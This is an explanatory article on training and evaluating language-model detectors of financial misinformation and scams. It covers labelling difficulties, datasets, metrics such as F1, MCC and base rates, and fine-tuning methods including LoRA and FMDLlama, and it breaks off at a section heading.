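# Detecting fraudulent and misleading financial content with fine-tuned large language models

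## What is fraudulent or misleading financial content, and how can a language model flag it?

Financial misinformation consists of false or misleading statements about companies, markets, prices or money, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. It appears in news headlines, social media posts, text messages, investment promotions and company reports, and checking it by hand is slow and laborious. Researchers have therefore trained language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to flag suspect texts. These models, called detectors, give each text a label such as true, false, scam or misleading.

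Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress in March by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. About half of that, $7.9 billion, went to investment scams. The true total is certainly higher, because most victims never complain to any authority. The figure also probably misses most of what investors lose when a company makes its results look better than they are or a false headline moves the market, because it counts consumers' own reports of fraud.

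### False, misleading and fraudulent

A false statement is one that the facts contradict. On 7 April 2025, posts on X reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the US National Economic Council, had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. Hassett had given a noncommittal answer, and the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim false (Czopek, 2025, *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*). The market swung by 8 percent in about half an hour. According to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025), the headline apparently began with one person misreading Hassett's remark, which would make it an honest mistake.

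Misleading content leaves a wrong impression through emphasis, framing or omission, even if each sentence in it is true. In May 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2021) charged the sportswear company Under Armour with misleading investors about the sources of its growth. For six consecutive quarters, the company had pulled forward a total of $408 million in orders that customers wanted in later quarters. It attributed its growth to other factors and did not disclose the early shipments or the uncertainty they created about future sales. The revenue figures may still have been correct, since the SEC did not find that the company had broken accounting rules in recording those sales, according to Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog. Under Armour paid $9 million without admitting or denying the findings.

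Fraud is deliberate deception to gain money or property. In a "pig-butchering" scam, for instance, the scammer sends the victim a message that seems to have gone to the wrong number, then gradually steers the conversation toward a fake investment.

The terms overlap because "false" and "misleading" describe a text, while "fraud" describes what somebody was doing with it. A fraudster may use false or misleading statements, or may build trust for a while with entirely true ones.

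### Why omission and intent are hard to label

A wrong number is comparatively easy to identify. If an article reports a company's revenue growth as 28 percent and the company's filing reports 8 percent, a single check of the filing reveals the error, and two people who check it will nearly always agree.

A labeller can't identify a misleading omission just by checking the sentences on the page, because the relevant fact is missing from them. Rule 10b-5, a central US rule against fraud in buying and selling securities, bans untrue statements of material fact (eCFR, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*). It also bans leaving out a material fact that is "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading, judged "in the light of the circumstances under which they were made". To apply this rule to an omission, a labeller has to find the missing fact, decide whether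 it is material (roughly, whether it would matter to an investor), and work out what impression the surrounding statements gave at the time.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that private investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, where the company says nothing. They need a half-truth, meaning a statement that the missing fact makes misleading. The Court's example, which Cooley PubCo (2024) quotes, is a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth. A detector can examine the half-true statement, but the fact that makes it misleading is missing from the text.

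Intent is even harder to identify from the text. Other paragraphs of Rule 10b-5 cover schemes to defraud and practices that operate as a fraud, and evidence of a scheme usually comes from internal forecasts, emails and testimony. Regulators do not always need to prove intent, and the provisions that the SEC used against Under Armour do not require it, as the legal news site JD Supra notes. This matters for detectors because researchers often use SEC enforcement releases, the documents in which the agency sets out a violation, as their examples of fraud. A dataset that labeled every enforcement case as fraud would include Under Armour, even though the SEC did not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

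Some direct evidence suggests that people find tone harder to label than numbers. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite real market news in several ways, and two annotators judged whether each rewrite followed its instructions. The annotators agreed on 96 percent of the altered numbers but only 85 percent of the rewrites that exaggerated the sentiment. After further review, 53 of 315 sentiment items were still too ambiguous to use in the main test, compared with 20 of 775 number items. None of the rewrites relied on leaving out a fact, so the study gives no comparable figure for omissions, though they are probably no easier to label.

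Scam messages can also be hard to identify from their text alone. A request to log in to a bank account may have the same wording whether it comes from the bank or a thief. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) let annotators label messages "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". The "uncertain" label was for messages that even an expert could not classify without further information, such as the sender's address. Annotators gave this label to 802 of the 2,742 messages, or 29 percent.

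### Four kinds of content

Researchers have built detectors for four kinds of financial text, and the label means something different in each.

Claims are short statements that somebody can check, such as a politician's remark about taxes or a rumour about a currency. *Fin-Fact* (Rangapur, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known collection, with 3,369 claims from PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck, where professional fact-checkers publish verdicts. Each claim is labelled true (1,262 claims), false (1,462) or not enough information (645). The team picked out financial claims mainly by keyword, so the collection includes some that have little to do with finance. One example in the paper is about a billboard in Missouri that showed President Trump beside a Gospel quotation.

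Market news covers articles about shares, earnings and interest rates. Here researchers often make the false items themselves. The rewrites by Jiang and colleagues come in four types:

- reversing a direction, so that a stock that rose by 5 percent fell by 5 percent
- changing a number
- amplifying sentiment, so that a possible squeeze on profit margins becomes a risk of bankruptcy
- swapping a cause, so that raw material costs take the blame for a loss that tariffs brought about

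Such items have clean labels because the researchers know exactly what they changed, but they may not resemble the falsehoods that people actually spread.

Scam messages and investment promotions try to get money or sensitive information directly from the reader by email, text message, social media or phone. Topcuoglu and colleagues define online scams by their psychological method of exploiting trust, fear or urgency. The label for this kind of text depends more on the sender's purpose than on whether any one sentence is true.

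Company reports are the annual and quarterly filings that public companies must make, including the management discussion, in which managers explain the results. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from these filings and from SEC enforcement releases. In one typical case, a company credits its growth to customer demand but does not disclose that it booked revenue too early or pushed more stock onto its distributors than they could sell. The figures in such a report can agree with one another and the prose can sound ordinary. To see the problem, a reader has to connect the explanation with the accounts and with known ways of manipulating them.

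Screening card or bank transactions is a different task because the data are tables of numbers and categories with little text (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2025, *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*).

### How a language model becomes a detector

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training sets the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The text that a user gives the model is called the prompt. A researcher can use the model as a detector by writing a prompt that describes the task, lists the permitted labels and ends with the text to classify, then reading the model's continuation as its classification. This is called zero-shot use if the prompt contains no worked examples and few-shot use if it contains a few, and the weights stay the same in both cases.

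Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The researcher collects many correctly labeled texts and trains the model further on them, so that the right label becomes a more probable continuation. Some methods, such as LoRA, train only a small set of added weights. The labels may come from fact-checkers, regulators, paid annotators or sometimes another model. For *EDINET-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of Japanese financial statements, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet assigned the fraud labels by judging whether the reasons stated in company documents pointed to fraud. Fewer than 5 percent of the cases it marked as fraud appeared to involve something other than fraud.

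Before training a model, researchers divide their labelled texts into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back to check how the model does on texts that it wasn't trained on. For *FMDLlama*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on Fin-Fact, using 1,562 claims for training, 1,304 for testing and 391 as a validation set, which researchers generally use to check progress during training.

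Attempts to detect deception from wording predate these detectors. Early classifiers, such as naive Bayes and logistic regression, relied largely on word counts. They learned which words were more common in scams and added up the evidence with little or no regard for word order. Accounting researchers tried similar methods on company documents. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) cites an earlier study titled "Accounting variables, deception, and a bag of words". "Bag of words" is the field's term for a text reduced to its word counts.

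Google's BERT, released in 2018, interprets each word using the words on both sides of it. It was trained to predict hidden words in text, and researchers could then fine-tune it on a modest number of labelled examples. BERT and its variant RoBERTa became the usual starting points for financial detectors. Both are small by later standards (BERT has 110 or 340 million weights, depending on the version) and need separate fine-tuning for each task. As classifiers, they return a label without an explanation.

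Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following written requests, removed some of those limits. FMDLlama appeared in September 2024, and its developers describe it as the first openly available instruction-tuned model for financial misinformation. One version started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The same fine-tuned model could judge a claim with supporting context, write an explanation, and sort news articles into real and fake. Later work has mostly fine-tuned instruction-following models in the same way or prompted a general model. Researchers still use BERT as well, and Topcuoglu and colleagues fine-tuned one in 2026 as a comparison. The larger models in their study, such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, were well behind the best available when the paper came out.

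### Leakage, shift and the three test conditions

A test set should represent the texts that a detector will process in use, but data leakage and distribution shift can make it unrepresentative. Data leakage occurs when the training data or the input contains information that reveals test answers and would be missing in real use. Distribution shift is a difference between a detector's training data and the data it processes later, such as texts from new companies, new sources or a later year, or new types of scam.

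One example of leakage in Fin-Fact is an entry on whether Joe Biden called for an "end to shareholder capitalism". In the accompanying summary, the fact-checkers begin by stating that "fear-mongering Facebook memes" misrepresented Biden's position. The claim is labelled false, and a model that reads the summary can predict that label while knowing almost nothing about Biden. Liu and colleagues included these summaries in the prompts for FMDLlama. A newly posted rumour would have no such summary, because fact-checkers would not yet have reviewed it.

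The information a model receives along with the text therefore matters as much as the choice of model. A detector returns the label *y* with the highest probability P(*y* | input), and published tests use three different types of input.

**Text with evidence.** The model receives a claim and relevant documents, and judges whether the documents support the claim. Human fact-checkers do something similar at the end of an investigation. Someone has to find the documents first, and in most datasets fact-checkers have already done so.

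**Text alone.** The model receives only one paragraph and must label it true or false, much like someone reading a headline in the first few minutes after it appears. Jiang and colleagues call this reference-free detection and argue that careful readers can often sense a subtle manipulation from cues inside the paragraph. That seems plausible for exaggerated language, but much less so for a growth figure changed from 8 to 28 percent, which may read just as smoothly as the original.

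A model can be given an original text and an altered copy and asked to name the type of change: direction, number, sentiment or cause. An editor would have both texts when comparing a republished story with the news agency's original. But comparing the texts already reveals that they differ, so a high score measures how well the model describes an alteration and is only weak evidence that it would notice one without the original.

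## How is a detector scored, and what can the score hide?

A detector errs when it passes a bad item (a miss) or flags a clean one (a false alarm). Most published scores combine the counts of these errors and of the correct answers into a single number. That number often depends as much on how common bad items were in the test as on the detector.

### Four counts

A confusion matrix is the table of those counts. With two labels it has four cells.

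| | Item is bad | Item is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP), a false alarm |
| Detector passes it | false negative (FN), a miss | true negative (TN) |

The common measures all come from these cells:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all items that get the right label.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are bad.
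- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of bad items that the detector flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of clean items that it passes. The false positive rate is 1 minus this.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with perfect precision and 10 percent recall has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

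F1 doesn't count true negatives, so a useless detector can look passable. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting*, fine-tuned several models to recognise scams in synthetic phone conversations. On one dataset, LlamaGuard, a Meta model built for content moderation, had an F1 of 0.66 and missed no scams, but it flagged 95 percent of the innocent conversations. The dataset seems to have been roughly half scams, in which case flagging every conversation would score about the same.

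Hossain and colleagues published the error rates next to F1, so a reader can check the figures against one another. In one of their tables, a BERT model has an F1 of 0.981 and a miss rate of 0.124 on the same data. But that miss rate implies a recall of 0.876, so F1 can't exceed 0.934 even with perfect precision. At least one figure must be wrong, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells:

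MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1, where every label is wrong, through about 0 for guessing, to 1 for perfect labels. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because accuracy and F1 can look inflated on unbalanced data, while MCC is high only if the detector does well on all four cells of the confusion matrix (true and false positives, true and false negatives). Suppose 90 percent of a test set is fraudulent or misleading and a detector flags everything. Its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, and software usually reports it as 0.

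### One detector, three base rates

If a detector with 96.3 percent recall and specificity screens 100,000 items and half of them are bad, it catches 48,150 bad items and raises 1,850 false alarms, so its precision is also 96.3 percent. The 96.3 percent figure matches the accuracy that *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) reported for a competition with evenly split data.

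Now suppose that only 1 percent of the 100,000 items are bad and the detector is the same. It catches 963 of the 1,000 bad items, but it also wrongly flags 3.7 percent of the 99,000 clean ones, or 3,663. Only 963 of its 4,626 alarms are right, a precision of about 21 percent.

| Base rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48,150 | 1,850 | 1,850 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 0.96 | 0.93 |
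| 1% | 963 | 37 | 3,663 | 96.3% | 20.8% | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 0.1% | 96 | 4 | 3,696 | 96.3% | 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *R* and specificity *S*:

precision = *bR* / [*bR* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *S*)]

The second term in the denominator represents false alarms, and it becomes much larger than the first when bad items are rare. For this detector, half of all alarms are false once the base rate falls to 3.7 percent. Specificity would have to rise from 96.3 to about 99 percent to keep precision at 50 percent with a base rate of 1 percent.

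Accuracy is the least informative column. It stays at 96.3 percent at every base rate, yet when only 1 percent of items are bad, a program that never flags anything would be 99 percent accurate. MCC changes with the base rate, so an MCC from a balanced test doesn't carry over to a stream where bad items are rare. Recall and specificity do carry over if the bad items and the clean items each resemble those in the test.

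Published test sets usually contain a much higher share of bad items than a working detector would see. Of the 2,742 messages that Topcuoglu and colleagues collected, 1,295 are scams. Many came from a Reddit forum where people post messages they already suspect, so the share in an ordinary inbox is probably much lower. A balanced test is a sensible way to measure recall and specificity with few items, but its precision and F1 are misleading as forecasts of how the detector will perform in use.

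### More than two labels

Many financial datasets have three labels, such as true, false and not enough information. Each label has its own precision, recall and F1, so a researcher who wants one number has to combine the scores across labels.

Micro-averaging pools the counts from all classes before computing precision and recall. If every item has exactly one correct label and the detector assigns it exactly one, each mistake adds one false positive (for the class the detector chose) and one false negative (for the correct class). The pooled totals of false positives and false negatives are therefore equal, so micro-precision and micro-recall both equal the number of correct answers divided by the total number of answers, which is accuracy. Their harmonic mean, micro-F1, also equals accuracy, so reporting both scores for such a task adds no information. *A Closer Look at Classification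 Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives the proof that they are equal.

Micro-F1, like accuracy, is weighted towards common classes. With a simple prompt, Meta's Llama 3 8B reached a micro-F1 of 0.482 in the scam study. It correctly labelled 98.5 percent of the scams but only 1.9 percent of the clean messages, about 12 of 645. A program that labelled every message a scam would have scored 0.472.

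Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. Every class counts equally, however few items it has, so poor results on one class lower the average. Llama 3 8B called nearly everything a scam. Its F1 was 0.648 for scams, 0.036 for clean messages and 0.079 for uncertain ones. Its macro-F1 was therefore 0.254, which is a much fairer measure of the model than its F1 for scams alone.

The published macro-F1 for that model, however, is 0.416. Topcuoglu and colleagues used a different formula with the same name. They averaged precision and recall separately over the three classes, then took the harmonic mean of the two averages. Jiang and colleagues, in their study of altered market news, averaged the F1 scores of the classes instead. Macro-F1 figures from the two studies would therefore not be comparable even if the tasks were the same.

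Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that calculating macro F1 from averaged precision and recall never gives a lower result than averaging the F1 scores of each class, and that the gap can reach 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier gets only 200 of 10,200 items right because it puts 10,000 members of class B into class A. Class A has perfect recall but almost no precision, while class B has perfect precision but almost no recall. Averaging the F1 scores gives 0.02. The other formula gives 0.505, because B's precision raises the average precision and A's recall raises the average recall.

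Something similar happened in the scam study when Mistral 7B, a small model, had to write out arguments for and against before answering. Its published macro-F1 rose from 0.452 to 0.493, but the average of its three per-class F1 scores fell from 0.408 to 0.273. Its recall on scams fell from 58.5 to 10.3 percent because it began calling almost everything uncertain. Topcuoglu and colleagues note that the model got worse on micro-F1 and on scams. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the per-class F1 scores, and ask researchers at least to state which formula they used.

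A third variant, weighted F1, averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size. For the detector in the table above, at a base rate of 1 percent, it would be 0.97, even though four alarms in five are false. Opitz also shows that weighted F1 can fall when a classifier gets an extra item right.

A small test can also make a ranking unreliable. Topcuoglu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on 300 messages, where BERT reached a micro-F1 of 0.590 and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.553, a difference of 11 messages. With 300 messages, the 95 percent margin of error around either score is between 5 and 6 percentage points, so the ranking could easily reverse on another sample.

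### Scores across all thresholds

Many detectors produce a number for each item, such as the probability of the label "scam", and flag the item if that number passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad items and raises more false alarms. All the measures so far describe performance at a single threshold, but two others summarise it across the whole range.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two bad items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean items score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one clean item, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5.

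The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. A common estimate of the area under it is the average of the precision values measured as the threshold reaches each bad item. In the example, the two bad items rank first (precision 1) and third (precision 2/3), so the estimate is 0.83.

The two areas agree here, but they differ when clean items become more common. If we replace each clean item with ten copies, the ROC area is still 0.83 because the share of pairs in the right order hasn't changed. But the second bad item now comes after ten false alarms, so its precision is 2/12 and the average precision falls to 0.58. When fraud is rare, the precision-recall area is therefore closer to what a reviewer with a queue of alarms would experience. Random scores give a precision-recall area of roughly the base rate, so a reader needs to know that rate to interpret the result.

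Either area can also show that a poor result comes from a badly placed threshold. The LlamaGuard detector that flagged 95 percent of innocent conversations had a precision-recall area of 0.75, on data where random scores would give about 0.5. It ranked scams above innocent conversations more often than chance, so a higher threshold would probably have separated the two better.

Chicco and Jurman (2023) argue that the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the area under the ROC curve as the standard measure. Their case is good when the decision threshold is already fixed, since the ROC area also reflects thresholds that nobody would use. It is weaker when the threshold is still open, because a single MCC describes performance at only one threshold.

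Neither area measures calibration. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often items turn out to be bad, so that about 80 percent of the items it scores at 80 percent are bad. Dividing every score by ten would ruin the calibration but leave both areas unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same. To check calibration, researchers sort items into bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share of its items that were bad.

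Calibration depends on the base rate too. A detector calibrated on evenly split data will greatly overestimate the probability that an item is bad on a stream where only 1 percent are. If bad and clean items otherwise look the same as before, this can be corrected by multiplying the detector's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, here 1/99. A score of 0.963 means odds of 26 to 1. Dividing by 99 gives about 0.26 to 1, or a probability of 21 percent.

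### Answers that fit no label

Older classifiers always return one of the permitted labels, but a language model writes text, and may say that it can't verify the claim or discuss it at length without reaching a verdict. Evaluators have to decide how to score such answers.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 messages, gives 200 unusable answers and labels 720 correctly. If the researcher drops the unusable answers, accuracy is 720 out of 800, or 90 percent. Counting them as errors gives 72 percent. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every message gets a label, but here it can differ from both figures, because an unusable answer adds a false negative but no false positive. Precision is then 0.90, recall 0.72 and micro-F1 0.80.

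Jiang and colleagues scored only valid answers and reported the number of invalid ones separately. When models judged single paragraphs without examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave 1,099 invalid answers and GPT-4.1 gave none. Their accuracies were similar, at 51.0 and 52.7 percent, but covered different sets of paragraphs. If a model tends to break the required format on difficult texts, excluding those answers makes its test easier. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama gave only 1 invalid answer and its accuracy fell to 49.3 percent. The model may have become less accurate, or its score may have fallen because it now included paragraphs missing from the first score.

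This study published the number of invalid answers, which at least lets a reader see the problem. For a detector in use, the fairest score treats an invalid answer according to what the system would do with the item. If the system would let the message through, an invalid answer on a scam is a miss.

### Scoring a written explanation

Some detectors also explain their verdicts, and researchers usually score the explanation by comparing it with a reference text. ROUGE counts overlapping words. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers can report each as precision, recall or F1.

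ROUGE-1 scores an explanation by the words it shares with a reference, so it can rate a wrong explanation above a correct one. If the reference is "The claim is false because revenue rose 8 percent," a model that writes "The claim is false because revenue rose 28 percent" matches eight of the nine words and scores 0.89. A model that writes "Sales grew by 8 percent, so the statement is wrong" gives the correct figure but shares only four words with the reference and scores 0.42.

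BERTScore was designed to penalize paraphrases less. A model such as BERT turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The program matches each word of the explanation to the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It then matches each word of the reference to the most similar word in the explanation to get recall, and combines the two into an F1 score. "Sales grew" therefore gets credit for resembling "revenue rose". But "8" and "28" also appear in similar contexts, as do "rose" and "fell", so altering or reversing a fact may lower the score very little.

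These choices have decided competition results. *FinNLP-FNP-LLMFinLegal-2025 Shared Task* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 challenge on checking financial claims. The organisers ranked teams by the average of micro-F1 and ROUGE-1, using the dataset's evidence text as the reference explanation. GGbond finished second with a micro-F1 of 0.796, ahead of 1-800-SHARED-TASKS with 0.828, because its explanations overlapped more with the reference. At the bottom of the ranking, Capybara finished behind a team whose micro-F1 was almost 8 points lower. Capybara had used a search engine and prompting instead of fine-tuning, so its model had not been trained on the references' wording.

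The winning team, Dunamu ML, had a ROUGE-2 score of 0.79. Two people explaining the same verdict independently would rarely share so many word pairs. The model probably took most of its wording from the fact-checkers' own text. Its explanations may therefore be accurate, but they are little evidence that it can explain a new claim.

Even a correct explanation may have nothing to do with how the model reached its label. Someone has to check the explanation against the sources to find out whether it is true, and run a separate experiment to test whether the label depends on the stated reason. For example, they could change the fact that the explanation cites and see whether the label changes.

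### Setting the threshold by cost

F1 puts equal weight on a miss and a false alarm, but the people who bear the consequences rarely would. Let *C*(miss) be the cost of passing a bad item and *C*(alarm) the cost of flagging a clean one, each compared with the cost of the right decision. If an item is bad with probability *p*, passing it costs *p* × *C*(miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*(alarm). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

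*p* > *C*(alarm) / [*C*(alarm) + *C*(miss)]

Suppose a missed scam costs $495 and a false alarm costs $5 of a reviewer's time. The threshold is 5/(5 + 495), so the detector should flag anything with at least a 1 percent chance of being a scam. If a miss costs $150 and a false alarm costs $50, perhaps because it holds up a legitimate payment, the threshold rises to 50/(50 + 150), or 25 percent.

At its current threshold, the detector from the worked example is worth running under the first set of costs but not the second. At a base rate of 1 percent, it makes 37 misses and 3,663 false alarms. Under the first set, these errors cost $36,630, compared with $495,000 for flagging nothing, so the detector saves money despite a precision of only 21 percent. Under the second, they cost $188,700, compared with $150,000 for flagging nothing, so the operator would do better to switch it off or raise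 the threshold until the alarms were worth their cost.

The formula requires a calibrated probability for the stream, which many systems don't have. Hossain and colleagues propose several ways to score a conversation, one of which includes the sum of the individual message scores. That sum grows with the length of the conversation. Forty harmless messages that score 0.05 each add 2.0 to the total, while two blatant scam messages that score 0.9 each add 1.8, so a fixed threshold could flag a long chat between friends but not a short fraud.

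## How is a model fine-tuned for this task, and what does it gain?

The fine-tuning steps are much the same for doubtful claims, fake news and scam messages. Liu and colleagues used them to build FMDLlama, which they released in September 2024 and published in 2025.

### From labelled texts to training pairs

FMDLlama's training data came from two collections. The first was Fin-Fact, Rangapur and colleagues' collection of fact-checkers' verdicts on financial claims. Liu and colleagues dropped the claims that had no written explanation, which left 3,257 of 3,369. The second was Financial Truth Guard, a set of real and fake news articles about financial markets, available on GitHub. Liu and colleagues took 2,500 real and 2,500 fake articles from it.

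| Dataset | Labels | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-Fact | true, false, not enough information | 1,562 | 391 | 1,304 |
| Financial Truth Guard | real, fake | 2,900 | 600 | 1,500 |

Each item then became an instruction and an answer. The instruction for a Fin-Fact claim describes the task, lists three numbered labels, sets the format of the answer, and ends with the claim, a summary and some background. The answer is a label followed by the fact-checkers' explanation. The instruction for a news article limits the answer to "fake" or "true", with no explanation. A script converts these pairs into the model's dialogue format. According to the project's notes, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, formats differ between model families, so anyone who swaps the model also has to change the script.

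FMDLlama writes its label before its explanation. Because a language model generates text from left to right, the written explanation can't have helped it produce the label.

### The loss and the updates

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let *q* be the instruction and *r*₁ … *r*_T the *T* tokens of the correct answer. The training loss for that example is

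loss = −(1/*T*) × Σₜ log P(*r*ₜ | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁)

The sum includes only the answer tokens. The instruction is part of the model's input, but the model isn't penalized for failing to predict it. If the model gives the correct label token a probability of 0.25, that token adds −ln 0.25 = 1.39 to the sum, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

Training gives every token in the answer equal weight, including those in the explanation. If the explanation is a hundred words long, the label is one token among more than a hundred, so most of the training goes into imitating the fact-checkers' prose. FMDLlama's results fit this. Fine-tuning raised the ROUGE-2 score (shared word pairs) of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.08 to 0.35 and its accuracy on the labels from 64 to 74 percent.

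To reduce the loss, the training program calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Liu and colleagues used AdamW, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. They went through the 4,462 training examples three times (three epochs), averaging the gradient over batches of 128, which comes to about 105 updates. The learning rate rose gradually to 0.000001 over the first 5 percent of training. An AdamW update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so few weights can have changed by much more than 0.0001, a very light adjustment to an already trained model.

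The training loss usually keeps falling even after a model has begun to memorise its examples. Researchers therefore save checkpoints (copies of the weights) at intervals, score each one on the validation set and keep the best. They should run only that checkpoint on the test set. If they instead report the highest of several checkpoints' test scores, they have used the test answers to choose the model, and the score will be too high.

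### Writing a label or adding a classification layer

FMDLlama writes its label as text. BERT and RoBERTa, the older and smaller models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for comparison, use a classification layer instead. The model condenses the text into a list of numbers *h*, and a small new matrix *W*_c turns that list into one score per label:

*s* = *W*_c*h* + *b*,  P(label *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

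In the smaller version of BERT, *h* has 768 numbers, so a layer for three labels adds 768 × 3 + 3 = 2,307 weights. Training minimises −log P(correct label) and normally adjusts the rest of the model along with the new layer.

A classification layer always returns a permitted label, along with a probability (not necessarily calibrated) that the operator can use to set a threshold. A model that writes its answers as text can handle several tasks with one set of weights and add an explanation, but its output may not match the required format. It can also supply a probability, since an operator could, for example, compare the probabilities of "0" and "1" as the next token in FMDLlama, whose labels begin with a digit.

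A model's form of output is a separate choice from its size, since a researcher can also put a classification layer on Llama. This makes it hard to say why FMDLlama beat RoBERTa on Fin-Fact. Liu and colleagues suggest that smaller models handle long, complex texts poorly. Another possible reason is that BERT and RoBERTa accept only about 512 tokens, so their input may have left out the end of long entries.

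### LoRA

Full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory because it updates every weight, and training with AdamW requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each one, in addition to the weight itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them.

Suppose a weight matrix *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA replaces it with

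*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and α is a fixed scaling constant. The rank *r* is small, often 8 or 16. Matrix *A* squeezes the input down to *r* numbers, and *B* expands them again to the size of the output. *B* starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins to change it.

Llama 3.1 8B contains matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning trains all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights in such a matrix. LoRA at rank 16 instead trains two smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, with 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights each. Together they have 131,072 weights, which is 0.78 percent as many as full fine-tuning trains, and rank 8 would halve that.

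The computer still has to hold the frozen weights, so the total memory saving is smaller than that percentage suggests. After training, the operator can add *BA* to *W* once and run the detector at its original speed, or keep one frozen model and swap in a small pair of matrices for each task. LoRA can't make every change that full fine-tuning can, but with a few thousand training examples this probably matters less than the quality of the data.

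Liu and colleagues describe no added matrices for FMDLlama, so they presumably updated all 8 billion weights. They trained the model on two Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and used the DeepSpeed software to reduce the memory needed.

### What FMDLlama gained

Liu and colleagues built one version of FMDLlama from Llama 2 7B and another from Llama 3.1 8B. The 2024 preprint gives these accuracies:

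| Model | Fin-Fact | Financial Truth Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 32.0% | 31.0% |
| FMDLlama, from Llama 2 7B | 69.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| FMDLlama, from Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 99.5% |
| ChatGPT, untuned | 72.7% | 68.0% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 62.2% | 98.5% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 68.2% | 99.6% |

On Fin-Fact, fine-tuning took the Llama 3.1 model from well behind ChatGPT to slightly ahead of it. The fine-tuned model gave 119 more correct answers out of 1,304 than the untuned one, a solid gain. Its lead over ChatGPT was only 12 answers, which could easily be chance. All of these models are now far behind the best available, so we can't tell much from this ranking about whether a fine-tuned 8B model would beat a current general one.

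Some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required form rather than from getting better at telling true from false. The news test contains equal numbers of real and fake articles, so random guessing would score about 50 percent, but Llama 2 7B scored only 31 percent before fine-tuning. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, since it's unlikely that it could recognise fake news and consistently chose the wrong label. If so, some of its 63-point improvement must come from learning the answer format.

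The preprint's F1 comparison of FMDLlama and RoBERTa on Fin-Fact needs correcting. FMDLlama scores 0.736 and RoBERTa 0.566, a gap of 17 points. But the large models' F1 scores equal their accuracy, which makes them micro-F1, while RoBERTa's is apparently macro-F1. The two models are only 5 points apart in accuracy.

### A near-perfect score on news

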